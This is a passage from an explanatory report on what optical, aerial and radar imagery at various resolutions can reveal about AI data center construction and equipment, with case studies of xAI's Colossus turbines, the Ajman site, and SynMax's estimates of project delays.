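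At a GSD of 10 cm, a Trane fan is almost 10 pixels across and the deck between two fans is about 4, so an analyst can easily count the fans. The smaller pixels alone raise the NIIRS rating by about 1.6 levels compared with 30 cm. Photographers in small planes can also shoot at an angle to show the sides of the machines, where doors, pipes and air intakes help identify them.

An analyst may need the finer image for only one building. If an aerial photograph shows 24 fans on each chiller beside that building, and a later satellite image shows boxes of the same length beside the next building, the analyst can reasonably assume that those also have 24 fans each. This could be wrong, because the company may have changed suppliers or ordered a different model with a similar housing.

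Survey companies choose where and when they take aerial images, and anyone who wants a different date has to pay for a flight. Aircraft, unlike satellites, also need a country's permission to fly over it. Aerial images might therefore be available for checking an international agreement only if the inspected country allowed the flights.

### Boxes that look alike

Detecting a box is easy at either resolution, but identifying it can be difficult, since an 18-fan chiller and a backup generator have almost the same outline. At 30 cm, an analyst can usually see dark fan openings on the chiller and a plain top on the generator.

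At 50 cm the fans merge, but they still darken the chiller. On the Trane pattern, fan openings make up about 42% of the top. If the openings reflect 10% of the light and the metal around them reflects 50%, the top as a whole averages 33%, so it looks a third darker than a plain enclosure in the same paint. Different paint can hide this difference, because a pale chiller and a gray generator could look equally bright.

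The generator's longer shadow can also help identify it. With the sun 30° above the horizon, the difference is about 4 m, or 13 pixels at 30 cm and 8 at 50 cm. This helps only at the edge of a row, because shadows between closely spaced machines fall on the next machine instead of open ground.

Johnson's criteria, which are probably too pessimistic here, put the chance of recognizing a chiller at 55% in a 30 cm image and about 20% in a 50 cm image. A lone box in a 50 cm image could be several things, but thirty identical boxes with dark tops beside a data hall are probably chillers, especially if another row nearby has plain tops.

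#### Turbines and generators

At 50 cm, a gas turbine of about 30 MW measures roughly 30 to 40 pixels by 6 to 8, only a little larger than a backup generator, so its exhaust stacks and air-inlet filters are more useful for identifying it. At Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists also pointed to features shaped like mushroom caps. Backup generators had no such distinctive features, so the Federation identified them by their long, pale, rectangular shape and their arrangement in rows.

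Analysts can seldom identify a turbine's exact model from an image, but a permit can list it. According to the energy data company Cleanview, permit documents for Abilene list five General Electric turbines and a number of Solar Titan 350s, totaling 360 MW. The state filing lists the General Electric turbines at 34.1 MW each, and Cleanview gives 35 MW for a Titan 350 at another site. Five of each would total about 346 MW, so the ten finished and unfinished turbines that Epoch AI saw in September 2025 fit the permit fairly well.

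#### Batteries and shipping containers

Some AI data centers also have large batteries, which store electricity for when the grid is strained or the computers' demand changes suddenly. Tesla's Megapack, a common model, is a white box about 9 m long and 1.7 m wide. A standard shipping container is 2.4 m wide and either 6.1 or 12.2 m long. The widths differ by a little over two pixels at 30 cm and about one and a half at 50 cm, so an analyst has to tell the two apart mainly by their arrangement. Batteries stand in straight, dense blocks near electrical equipment, while storage containers tend to be scattered. The Federation interpreted a group of white objects at Colossus as mobile containers because they stood in an open, unpaved lot with other movable equipment.

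### Crowded rows

The best published evidence on how resolution affects a count comes from cars. *You Only Look Twice* (2018) tested software on aerial images of cars in Utah with a GSD of 15 cm, and on copies blurred and shrunk to simulate coarser resolutions. The cars were about 3 m in size, close to the width of a chiller or generator. The paper scored the software by F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when the software misses cars or reports false ones. F1 was 0.92 at 15 cm and still 0.87 at 60 cm. At every resolution finer than 86 cm, the software's total count was within 4% of the true number of cars.

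A total can be accurate even when F1 is low, because a missed car and a false one cancel out in the total. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports 121 chillers at the Colossus 2 site, also in Memphis, for September 8, 2025. An error of 4% there would be about five chillers.

The software did worst in a junkyard with 2,860 cars, where its F1 score was 0.67, compared with an average of 0.90 across all the test scenes. Chillers are arranged more neatly than junked cars, but the result suggests that a count from a crowded yard is less reliable than one from a well-spaced row at the same resolution.

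The test differs from counting chillers in other ways. The researchers had thousands of labeled cars for training, and they drew the labels on the sharp 15 cm originals. They also trained a separate network for each resolution, because a network trained at 30 cm performed poorly on coarser images. Software trained on 30 cm pictures of chillers could have a similar problem with cheaper 50 cm pictures.

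Tests on other objects also suggest that whole machines can still be detected at 50 cm. *From Pixels to Planes* (Ciolino and Maddox, 2024) simulated images with GSDs from 0.3 to 2.4 m and found that software needed 0.86 m or finer to detect most aircraft accurately. Neither study tested whether software could count parts of an object, such as engines or fans.

#### How narrow a gap can be

Owners short of land may put chillers closer together than Trane's general guidance suggests. With a blur 1.5 pixels wide, a 0.9 m gap keeps about 84% of its contrast in a 50 cm image, so the chillers should still look separate. A 0.3 m gap keeps about 57% in a 30 cm image and 36% in a 50 cm image. A row of pale chillers 0.3 m apart on pale concrete could look like a single long object.

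The analyst can then measure the length of the row and divide it by the spacing of the machines. Twenty chillers placed every 4.35 m form a row about 85 m long, and a measurement error of one meter is less than a quarter of one chiller's spacing. This method assumes that every position is occupied, which the analyst needs to check while construction is under way. It also requires a reliable figure for the spacing, either from a clearer part of the row or from a site plan.

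#### Battery yards

Battery yards are among the most crowded parts of a campus. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted 119 Megapacks in three clusters at Colossus 1, xAI's original Memphis site, in satellite images from May 2026. Its timeline for the site lists 168 Megapacks in May 2025. Cleanview doesn't explain the difference of 49. xAI may have moved some, one of the figures may be wrong, or tightly packed units may have blurred together in the images.

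Colossus 2 has a larger battery yard. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) reports that the news outlet Canary Media counted 720 Megapacks there in satellite imagery from July 11, 2026. Neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, has confirmed the number. Multiplying rows by units per row suits a yard of that size, but an error in the number per row would be repeated across every row.

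#### Cooling towers and fan arrays

Cooling towers often stand in blocks with no gaps between them, but an analyst can count the fans instead. The fans in Omaha are 5.5 m across, which is 18 pixels at 30 cm and 11 at 50 cm.

Colossus 2 uses another form of cooling without separate boxes. Epoch AI describes large arrays of air-cooled condensers and dry coolers there, some of which it labels "6x24". Fans are again the natural thing to count. Epoch AI could tell that one array had larger fans than the array beside it, although its record for the site also draws on drone images.

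### The turbines at Colossus

The best-known counts of power equipment at an AI data center come from xAI's Colossus sites. The company brought in gas turbines, many on trailers, because it wanted electricity sooner than the grid could supply it. Local residents and environmental groups wanted to know how many there were because the turbines pollute the air and xAI lacked permits for them.

On March 31, 2025, a photographer took aerial pictures of Colossus 1 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal organization. The center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* reports 35 turbines, more than twice the 15 in xAI's permit application. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in the satellite image of October 19, 2025.

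According to the law center, xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after receiving notice of a lawsuit on June 17, so the drop from 35 to 12 doesn't mean that the satellite missed 23 turbines. On that date, the NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025) already reported that new satellite images showed some smaller turbines gone and three larger ones in their place. The images were evidently good enough to distinguish two sizes of turbine.

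The Federation argues that a satellite image could have revealed the 35 turbines in the first place. This is plausible because each turbine is several pixels wide even at 50 cm. But the evidence is indirect, since nobody has published an aerial count and a satellite count from the same day. Cleanview also found 12 turbines in an image from May 13, 2026, seven months after the image the Federation used, which gives some reason to think the count is repeatable.

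#### The power plant at Southaven

Colossus 2 draws power from a separate plant just over the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The number of turbines there rose so quickly that a count is meaningful only with a date.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 33 | Belief of the groups suing xAI, according to Cleanview |
| After the April lawsuit | 46 | State regulator, according to Cleanview |
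| Mid-May 2026 | About 59 | Cleanview's count from satellite images |
| August 2026 | 69 | State records, according to Gauld and colleagues |

The third figure has some independent support from Stanciuc (2026), *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, which reported in July that the number was also 59 in emails from the regulator. The two figures may refer to different days, and Cleanview calls its figure an estimate, but an exact match at a crowded site is encouraging. It also suggests that outsiders with a satellite image had a better count in May than the groups suing the company had a month earlier.

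The last figure comes from *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026), which used state records listing each turbine's type, capacity and arrival date. Someone could use such records to check old satellite counts turbine by turbine.

### Substations, in the open and indoors

An outdoor substation is easy to identify at 50 cm. A large transformer is about 10 to 20 pixels long and 6 to 12 wide, and the steel frames around it cast thin, distinctive shadows. The Federation of American Scientists found three substations at Colossus 1. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had labeled one as 150 MW. A newer one covered about the same area, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, an estimate that matched the utility's announced plans.

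That inference worked partly because both yards served the same site and had the same utility. Elsewhere, yards of equal size could differ widely in capacity. A nearby substation may also serve other customers, and an image doesn't show who receives the power.

Epoch AI notes that substations in China are often inside buildings, so an analyst may see no transformers there at all. The Federation says that substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates could also be indoors, and suggests several reasons for enclosing them, including heat and noise. Indoor substations may also use gas-insulated switchgear, which is insulated with sealed gas instead of open air and can therefore fit in a much smaller space.

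Finer resolution doesn't help when the transformers are inside a building, because the analyst sees only a roof at 30 cm or even 10 cm. Power lines leading to the building may identify it as a substation, but they don't show how many transformers it holds. An image taken during construction might show the number, if the builders install the transformers before they close the roof. The Federation similarly notes that a data hall's foundations can reveal the planned layout of its computers.

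Cooling equipment matters more where substations are indoors, because a government that moved its transformers indoors for ordinary engineering reasons would still need to keep most of its chillers outdoors. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* reports that satellite imagery of a data center in Ulanqab, China, showed all the chillers of one building in place, with only the roof left to finish.

#### Small electrical equipment

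Pad-mounted transformers are about 2 m on a side, or about 7 pixels across at 30 cm and 4 at 50 cm. An analyst can detect one on clear ground and may be able to count a regular row. To identify one, the analyst depends on its position beside the hall, since a storage bin or a small pump housing could look the same. Switchgear housings are larger but have just as few distinguishing features.

Cables can be detected even when they can't be counted. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* used red cables to judge whether substations were ready to supply the building. On March 6, 2025, the cables nearly connected the second substation. In September the third substation looked complete but had no visible connection, and by February 11, 2026, the red cables had reached the building. However, several cables lying side by side would look like one line, so their number and capacity would remain unknown.

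### Equipment by equipment

The verdicts in the table are based on each item's size and on the experience of Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists. They assume a reasonably sharp image and normal spacing. The sizes of the dry cooler, rooftop unit, turbine, battery and smaller electrical equipment are rough, so their pixel counts are too.

| Item | Pixels at 30 cm | Pixels at 50 cm | What an analyst can do at 30 cm | What an analyst can do at 50 cm |
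|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall the size of Abilene Building 3 | About 700 on a side | About 420 on a side | Identify from the equipment around it, and count | Same |
| Air-cooled chiller with 24 fans | 57 × 8.5 | 34 × 5 | Identify and count | Count; identify from dark top and position |
| Fan on a chiller | 3.2 across, 4.5 per repeat | 1.9 across, 2.7 per repeat | Count in a sharp image | Detect a dark or lumpy band; no reliable count |
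| Dry cooler | 10–43 × 3–8 | 6–26 × 2–5 | Count; hard to tell from a chiller | Count the larger ones; hard to tell from a chiller |
| Cooling tower with two fans | 37 × 18, each fan 18 across | 22 × 11, each fan 11 across | Identify and count, including fans | Same |
| Packaged rooftop unit | 10–50 × 7–10 | 6–30 × 4–6 | Count; usually identify | Count; identity uncertain |
| Backup generator | 46 × 9 | 28 × 5 | Identify and count | Count; possible confusion with a chiller |
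| Gas turbine, about 30 MW | 50–67 × 10–13 | 30–40 × 6–8 | Identify and count | Count; usually identify from stacks and filters |
| Battery container | 30 × 6 | 18 × 3 | Identify from arrangement; count if gaps are visible | Identify from arrangement; count uncertain in dense blocks |
| Large transformer outdoors | 17–33 × 10–20 | 10–20 × 6–12 | Identify and count | Identify; count if well separated |
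| Large transformer indoors | None | None | Detect the building only | Same |
| Pad-mounted transformer | 7 × 7 | 4 × 4 | Detect; count in a clear row; identify only from position | Detect on clear ground |
| Switchgear housing | 17–50 × 10–13 | 10–30 × 6–8 | Count; identify only from position | Same, with less confidence |
| Cable trench | About 3 wide | About 2 wide | Detect while open; can't count the cables | Same, if contrast is good |

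## What do 3 m and 10 m images show?

Images at 3 m and 10 m are useful for dating the stages of construction, though they are too coarse for counting chillers. Satellites take them every few days and they cost little or nothing, so an analyst can follow a site through the year and tell roughly when the builders cleared the land, closed each roof and filled the equipment yards.

Most of these images come from two sources. Sentinel-2, a pair of European Space Agency satellites, provides free images with a GSD of 10 m. PlanetScope, a fleet of small satellites owned by the American company Planet, photographs most land nearly every day, though clouds spoil many of the images. Planet delivers PlanetScope images with 3 m pixels, but their native resolution is 3.7 m, according to Kislik (2023) in *How High-Res Imagery & Change Detection can Change the World* and Planet (2025) in slides about a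 NASA data program.

### Cleared land, slabs and roofs

The large surfaces of a campus are easy to see. If Building 3 at Abilene is square, each side is 57 native PlanetScope pixels or 21 Sentinel-2 pixels long. Epoch AI traced the edge of the cleared land at Abilene in free Sentinel-2 images and measured 3.5 square kilometers, which matches the 875 acres reported in the real estate press.

Images at 3 m and 10 m can show ground clearing even though the image quality equation implies that detecting it takes a GSD of about 2.2 m, because the equation rates a single image viewed alone. An analyst with a year of Sentinel-2 images can compare the same field before and after clearing. Both satellites also record near-infrared light, which growing plants reflect strongly and bare soil reflects much less, so a freshly cleared field stands out.

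The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages of data-center construction that analysts can track, from site clearing to commissioning. The table below covers most of these stages. The assessments in it are estimates based on the size of each surface.

| Stage | Sentinel-2 (10 m) | PlanetScope (about 3 m) | What takes a sharper image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Clear | Clear, including access roads | Individual vehicles and materials |
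| Foundations | Large slabs | Slabs and their outlines | Planned layout of the computer rows |
| Steel frame | A change in tone at most | A change in tone, perhaps with shadows | Columns and beams |
| Roof | A pale rectangle | The finished and unfinished parts | Equipment on the roof |
| Substation | A gray pad | A gray pad with specks on it | Transformers |
| Cooling and generators | Long rows as a faint strip | Rows as a dark or mottled strip | Single machines and their fans |
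| Commissioning | No direct sign | No direct sign | Mostly other kinds of evidence |

The steel frame is the hardest structural stage to recognize. Columns and beams are usually well under a meter wide and several meters apart, so a 3 m or 10 m pixel blends them with the slab underneath. A roof is much easier to recognize because it is one large, even surface.

Software can sort construction into broad phases at similar resolutions. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (2024) describes a system built for a challenge from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The system searches wide areas for new construction and classifies it by phase, such as site preparation or active construction. Its inputs include Sentinel-2 images and sharper WorldView images reduced to a GSD of 2 m. It dates a project's start from the first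 sign of site preparation and its end from the last sign of active construction. Those two phases are much broader than the Federation's stages, and neither separates a steel frame from a finished shell.

### Rows of machines

A 24-fan chiller about 17 m long and 2.55 m wide covers 4.6 by 0.7 native PlanetScope pixels. Under Trane's general guidance, chillers stand 4.35 to 6.85 m apart, center to center, or 1.2 to 1.9 pixels. Even the widest spacing is below the theoretical minimum of two pixels for telling adjacent machines apart, and well below the realistic minimum of three. Backup generators are about as narrow as chillers. Machines of any kind would have to stand at least 11 m apart, center to center, to reach three pixels.

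Because of aliasing, twenty chillers spaced every 4.35 m could appear in a PlanetScope image as three or four faint lumps, and an analyst might mistake each lump for a large machine.

An isolated object is easier to detect. GIScience Blog's *Tracking Traffic from Space* describes software that finds vehicles on roads in PlanetScope images, even though a car is narrower than one pixel. A single chiller on an empty pad might also appear as a speck, but a viewer could not identify it as a chiller from the image alone.

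Images at these resolutions can show the appearance of a whole row of chillers. Those twenty chillers form a strip about 85 by 17 m, which is 23 by 4.6 PlanetScope pixels or 8.5 by 1.7 Sentinel-2 pixels. Suppose the bare concrete reflects 35% of the light, the tops of the chillers 33%, and the shaded gaps between them 8%. Chillers cover 59% of the strip, so installing them lowers its average reflectance from 35% to about 23%. Under a high summer sun that lights the gaps, the average would be 34%, and the new row would barely show. A single midday image is therefore weak evidence that a yard is still empty.

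At these resolutions, dividing the length of the strip by a known spacing gives only a rough count of chillers. An error of one pixel at each end adds up to 7.4 m in a PlanetScope image, or a little under two chillers, and 20 m in a Sentinel-2 image, or nearly five. Empty positions are also easy to overlook, because one missing chiller leaves a gap about 6 m wide, less than two pixels.

### Cable trenches

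An open cable trench about 1 m wide may be visible in a PlanetScope image even though it is much narrower than a pixel. It fills about 27% of each pixel it crosses squarely. If the dry surface reflects 30% of the light and the damp soil in the trench reflects 15%, the pixel's average drops to 26%. A four-point drop could be noise in a single pixel, but fifty such pixels in a row look like a line. In a Sentinel-2 image, the average drops only to 28.5%, which is much easier to miss.

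Digging a trench disturbs a strip of ground wider than the trench itself. Workers pile the soil alongside and drive machines up and down the route, so the strip may be 5 m wide or more. This makes the route easier to see, but the strip's width is a poor measure of the trench's width.

The visibility of a cable trench depends heavily on its surroundings. A strip of bare soil across a green field stands out, especially in near-infrared light. On a data center campus, builders have usually stripped the whole site already, so a new trench contrasts little with the soil around it. The cable route from a distant substation across farmland may be easier to follow than the last hundred meters to the data hall.

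Pipeline companies have a similar problem, because digging near a buried pipe can damage it. Ochs, Wiertz and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Risk Detection for Natural Gas Pipelines Using Low-Resolution Satellite Images*, trained software to find such threats in PlanetScope images. They located changes in sharper images on Google Earth, then collected 1,372 pairs of PlanetScope images from before and after each change. Their best network reached an F1 score of 70%.

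That result is encouraging for construction in general but is weaker evidence about trenches. Most of the threats that helicopter crews had reported along the pipelines were construction sites, followed by farming changes such as piles of harvested crops. Ochs and colleagues assumed that every important change would be visible at 3 m, though they acknowledged that small objects might not be. Every image pair in their collection contained a real change, so a company that watches thousands of kilometers of quiet pipeline would probably get a larger share of false alarms, some of them from sunlight glinting off buildings and cars.

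In *Satellite-Based Monitoring of Short-Duration Groundworks on Pipelines*, Blauw, Hoefsloot and Ižold studied a closer match: more than 15 small, brief excavations over two months in daily 3 m images. The Slovak oil company Slovnaft checked the results on the ground. They describe single-day digs as among the hardest to detect, because these leave little trace. A daily satellite has at most about one chance to photograph such a dig, but many chances to photograph a trench that stays open for two weeks while crews lay cable.

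Once workers refill the trench, the line begins to fade. Rain and traffic even out the soil's color within days or weeks, and on a campus, gravel or paving may cover it. In farmland, traces can last far longer. *A Google Earth Engine-enabled Python approach to improve identification of anthropogenic palaeo-landscape* (2020) uses Sentinel-2 images to look for ancient canals and riverbeds under the fields of Italy's Po Plain. These buried features hold more or less moisture than the surrounding soil, which changes the color of the ground or the growth of the crops. The marks show best during droughts or after plowing. However, old canals and riverbeds are usually much wider than a cable trench, so they are only weak evidence that a refilled trench would be visible at 10 m.

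An analyst could also mistake old channels, water pipes, sewers, drains, fence lines or dirt tracks for a trench. Software that looks only for lines has the same difficulty. *Automated Linear Disturbance Mapping via Semantic Segmentation of Sentinel-2 Imagery* (Nagel, Webster and colleagues, 2024) maps "linear disturbances", a category defined by shape. A line from a substation to a data hall is a good candidate for a power cable because of its route more than its appearance.

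### The Ajman data center

The Federation of American Scientists used both coarse and sharp images to check Khazna Data Centers' announcements about a 100 MW data center it was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The data center was to have 20 halls and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground.

A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supported the claim. It showed the outline of the site and a dark line inside it, which the Federation interpreted as disturbed ground. A sharper Airbus image on Google Earth, dated November 16, showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road. At 10 m, the Federation could confirm that work had started but couldn't tell what the workers were building, because the line could easily have been mistaken for a trench.

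On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation compared this with an Airbus image from April 3, which showed unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part. It concluded that the steel couldn't have been finished. The image was 18 days older than the press release, but images from May 28 and June 10 show that builders were still laying pale material, probably concrete slabs, over the dark base layer. The steel was nearing completion only around August 22, when part of the eastern end was still exposed.

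The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If Khazna meant the building's frame, the announcement was about four months early.

Analysts needed the sharp images to recognize the thin steel members, but probably not to see the bare ground. The planned footprint covers about 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels, so a large empty area at one end should have been visible at 10 m. An analyst with only free images could have doubted the announcement in April, but not known which stage the builders had reached. By November 13, the roof had advanced far enough for the Federation to see its progress in a Sentinel-2 image.

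### How many projects are late?

The best-known use of satellite images to judge data center schedules appeared in the Financial Times on April 17, 2026. According to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), a summary of the article, the satellite analytics company SynMax found that nearly 40% of US data center projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late. SynMax also estimated that builders hadn't started on more than 60% of the projects due in 2027. The 40% figure was an April forecast, not a count of projects that had already missed their dates.

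Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* explains that SynMax looked for milestones such as land clearing and foundation work, then checked them against permits, public statements and interviews. At a 1.4 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, images from early April showed six of ten planned plots cleared, with construction on only one. SynMax expected the first building in December 2026 at the earliest, and more realistically in 2027. OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on schedule.

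The December date is plausible as a best case. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) reports that construction at Shackelford began in September 2025, and that Crusoe opened the first phase at Abilene 15 months after starting, with crews working around the clock. At that pace, Shackelford's first building would be finished in December 2026. As of July 8, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed no IT power online there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that the whole site will be complete in late 2028.

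#### What SynMax could see

*Vulcan · Power Infrastructure & Data Centers* describes SynMax's source as weekly satellite and drone imagery but doesn't give a resolution. PlanetScope is a likely source, because Planet has announced that SynMax uses its daily images to monitor oil and gas wells. SynMax's *The Unseen Progress* also says the company identifies vehicles at a Google data center through "subtle color shifts", which is how a car would look at about 3 m. But Space Daily reports that SynMax has worked with BlackSky, whose satellites take sharper pictures, so the 40% figure may be based on a mix of imagery.

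Coarse images would have been enough to show the milestones that matter most to SynMax's forecast of when a site could open. *Stop Guessing, Start Knowing* explains that the company uses images to record when builders clear the land and when the first structure appears, then calculates the earliest opening date from the timelines of past projects. A developer that builds unusually fast could open a site before that date, though SynMax considers this unlikely.

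The result also depends on what counts as late. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) defines a delay by comparing construction progress with the opening date in a company's earnings guidance or in a database kept by the research firm IIR Energy. If the original date was unrealistic, a project can count as delayed even when the builders are working at a normal speed.

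Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, make this objection to a different estimate, reported by Bloomberg, that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. They argue that the estimate includes speculative projects that never had a realistic chance of opening that year. Their own end-of-2026 forecast for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells that forecast and competes with SynMax. The two findings are still compatible, because many projects can miss their announced dates without changing a forecast that did not rely on those dates.

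#### A site that stopped changing

Frequent images are especially useful for showing that construction isn't progressing. Fermi America raised $746 million in October 2025 to build what it called the world's largest data center, near Amarillo, Texas, and its crews began clearing land that month. The company later said on its website that the initial phase of construction was complete. Cleanview compared satellite images from February and April 2026 and found the site essentially unchanged, with no buildings started.

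SynMax reached the same conclusion separately. Its *Vulcan* describes a weekly score of 0 for no visible progress, 1 for limited progress and 2 for significant progress. Work before the first structure gets half weight. Crusoe broke ground at its Goodnight site in Texas about a month after Fermi started clearing, and had its first structures by February 18, 2026. Fermi still had none six months after it began.

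The Fermi site is also an exception to SynMax's proposed rule that land clearing is a reliable sign a project will be finished. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports only one cancellation among 136 GW of energy and data center projects with cleared land. But a stalled project doesn't count as canceled, so the figure is little help in predicting when the cleared sites will open.

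### When to buy a sharper image

Sharp images are too expensive to buy every week for every site. At $1,000 each, weekly images of one campus would cost $52,000 a year, and weekly images of the 850 planned data centers that Cleanview tracks would cost about $44 million. Analysts therefore use coarse images to decide which sites to buy sharp images of, and when.

Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 to follow land clearing and the construction of buildings and roofs, and buys sharp images to see the cooling equipment. It is reasonable to buy one when the roof is closed, but better to buy when a new dark strip appears beside the hall, since this suggests that the chillers have arrived. To see an indoor substation, a buyer needs an image taken before the roof goes on.

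A completed roof can be a misleading sign that a data center is finished. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a New Jersey data center, built for the cloud company Nebius, where the shell went up very quickly but the equipment took far longer. In September 2025 an executive said that delivery was imminent, but an image from December 15 showed that half of the first 50 MW building still lacked its rooftop chillers. In a 10 m image, the building might have looked finished months earlier.

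Software can raise the alert automatically. Planet's *Data Catalog* lists a feed that detects changes in roads and buildings. A simple comparison of two images is less dependable. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* describes a test in which analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies ran commercial change-detection software on two images of a missile base near Dawadmi, Saudi Arabia. The images came from Landsat, a US satellite program with 30 m pixels, and the software detected only changes in the shadows.

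The analysts then sorted the pixels of the earlier image into 30 classes by color, including infrared. One class matched buildings and some of the disturbed earth, and it covered much more ground in November 2014 than in April 2013. Nobody at the center had noticed the growth until 2018, when they worked with Planet to photograph the site with one of its sharper SkySat satellites and used that image to identify the new buildings as a ballistic missile factory. The article promotes the software that sorted the pixels, and the analysts already knew where to look when they tested it. Still, the growth visible in the 30 m images was a good reason to order a sharper image about four years before anyone did.

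Data center analysts face similar but shorter gaps. On July 8, 2026, Epoch AI had two high-resolution images of Shackelford, the latest from April 13. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, it also had two of another OpenAI site in Texas, the latest from March 21. Free Sentinel-2 images could show whether new roofs had appeared since those dates, but Epoch AI would have to buy another high-resolution image to count the chillers.

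## What can radar satellites see?

Radar satellites are good at detecting a new large metal object in a yard, even at night or through cloud, but poor at identifying it. No public test appears to have measured how well anyone can identify chillers, generators or transformers in radar images. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the sensors that researchers still need to assess for tracking data centers. Until they do, any judgment about how well radar can identify this equipment has to be based on physics, the machines' dimensions and tests on other objects.

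### How radar makes an image

A radar satellite flies at about 7.5 km per second and points its antenna to one side. If the antenna pointed straight down, echoes from equally distant points to the left and right would arrive at the same moment and be impossible to separate.

A radar satellite sends out thousands of pulses a second and records the echoes. The satellites of ICEYE, a Finnish company with a large fleet, transmit at 9.65 GHz, a wavelength of 3.1 cm. Each echo has a strength and a phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrived. A computer then turns these records into an image, using different information for each direction in the image.

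Across the flight path, the computer sorts echoes by their delay, since nearer objects return theirs sooner. Two objects can be told apart only if their echoes don't overlap in time. A pulse short enough to prevent overlap would carry too little energy, so the satellite sends a longer one that sweeps through a range of frequencies, and the computer compresses each echo afterward. The width of the sweep is the bandwidth, B, and the compressed echo lasts about 1/B seconds. Since the pulse travels out and back, the smallest difference in distance the radar can distinguish is about c/(2B), where c is the speed of light.

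That distance lies along the slanting line from the satellite to the ground. The incidence angle, i, is the angle at the target between the vertical and the line to the satellite. Two points on flat ground differ in distance from the satellite by only sin i times their separation, so the resolution on the ground is

c/(2B sin i)

ICEYE's sharpest standard images use a bandwidth of 1,200 MHz. The slant resolution is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, or 0.125 m. Dividing that by the sine of the incidence angle gives the ground resolution, which is 0.25 m at 30° and 0.37 m at 20°. A steeper view therefore gives a less sharp radar image, whereas an optical image is usually sharpest from overhead.

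Echo delay cannot separate points along the flight path, because a point ahead of the satellite and one behind it can be equally far away. An antenna 3 m long would spread its beam over about 6 km of ground at a distance of 600 km. To separate objects within that beam, the computer combines echoes the satellite collected from many positions. For each point on the ground, it calculates how the distance to the satellite changed during the pass, adjusts the phases to match, and adds the echoes. Echoes from that point reinforce each other, and those from elsewhere mostly cancel.

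The stretch of orbit over which the satellite collects the echoes works like one long antenna, called the synthetic aperture. The resolution along the path is about λR/(2L), where λ is the wavelength, R is the distance to the target, and L is the length of the aperture. At a distance of 600 km, a resolution of 0.25 m requires a path of about 37 km, which the satellite covers in five seconds.

The formula gives 0.41 m for a three-second collection and 0.08 m for a 15-second one, fairly close to the 0.5 m and 0.1 m that ICEYE's *Imaging Modes* lists for those lengths.

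### Speckle and bright corners

A patch of concrete 25 cm wide contains many small bumps, and each reflects a faint radar wave. The patch looks bright if the waves arrive in step and dark if they cancel. Neighboring patches of the same concrete therefore vary randomly in brightness, which gives the image a grainy texture called speckle. In an unaveraged image, the typical variation is as large as the average brightness.

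To reduce speckle, the computer can divide the synthetic aperture into shorter sections, make an image called a "look" from each, and average the looks. Averaging N looks divides the speckle by √N, but each look has coarser resolution because it comes from a shorter section. ICEYE's 25-second collections are long enough for three looks at 0.25 m, which leave speckle at 58% of the average brightness. Twelve looks at 1 m reduce it to 29%.

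Metal corners return a strong, steady echo. A smooth flat surface reflects most of a slanting radar pulse away from the satellite, like a mirror. But where two surfaces meet at a right angle, such as a steel wall and a concrete pad, the pulse can bounce off both and return to the satellite. A three-sided inside corner, like that of a box, does this over a wide range of angles.

Engineers measure how strongly an object reflects radar by its radar cross-section, the area of an idealized reflector that would return the same signal. A corner with three triangular faces whose shared edges have length a has a cross-section of 4πa⁴/(3λ²), where λ is the radar's wavelength. At ICEYE's wavelength, a corner with 10 cm edges has a cross-section of about 0.43 square meters. ICEYE lists the sensor noise in its sharpest mode as equivalent to a surface with a reflectivity of 3 to 6%. Over a 25 cm square,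 that noise is equivalent to a cross-section of 0.002 to 0.004 square meters. The corner is therefore at least 100 times brighter than the noise, while smooth concrete may disappear into it.

A bracket on a chiller can therefore appear brighter than the chiller's entire flat top. Brightness is also a poor guide to size, because doubling the length of a corner's edges makes its echo 16 times as strong.

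Each bright point also produces fainter copies, called sidelobes, in lines along and across the flight path. In ICEYE's standard images, the strongest sidelobes are about 1% as strong as the point itself, so even a 10 cm corner can create false specks as bright as the background. Larger corners could produce rows of these specks, which an analyst might mistake for small equipment.

### A chiller row beside a 20 m wall

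A radar image positions objects by their distance from the satellite. The top of a wall facing the satellite is nearer to it than the bottom, so the top appears shifted toward the satellite. This shift, called layover, is h/tan i for a wall of height h, where i is the angle between the radar beam and vertical. *SpaceNet 6* (Shermeyer, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) includes a radar image of Rotterdam in which three skyscrapers on a riverbank seem to jut out into the water.

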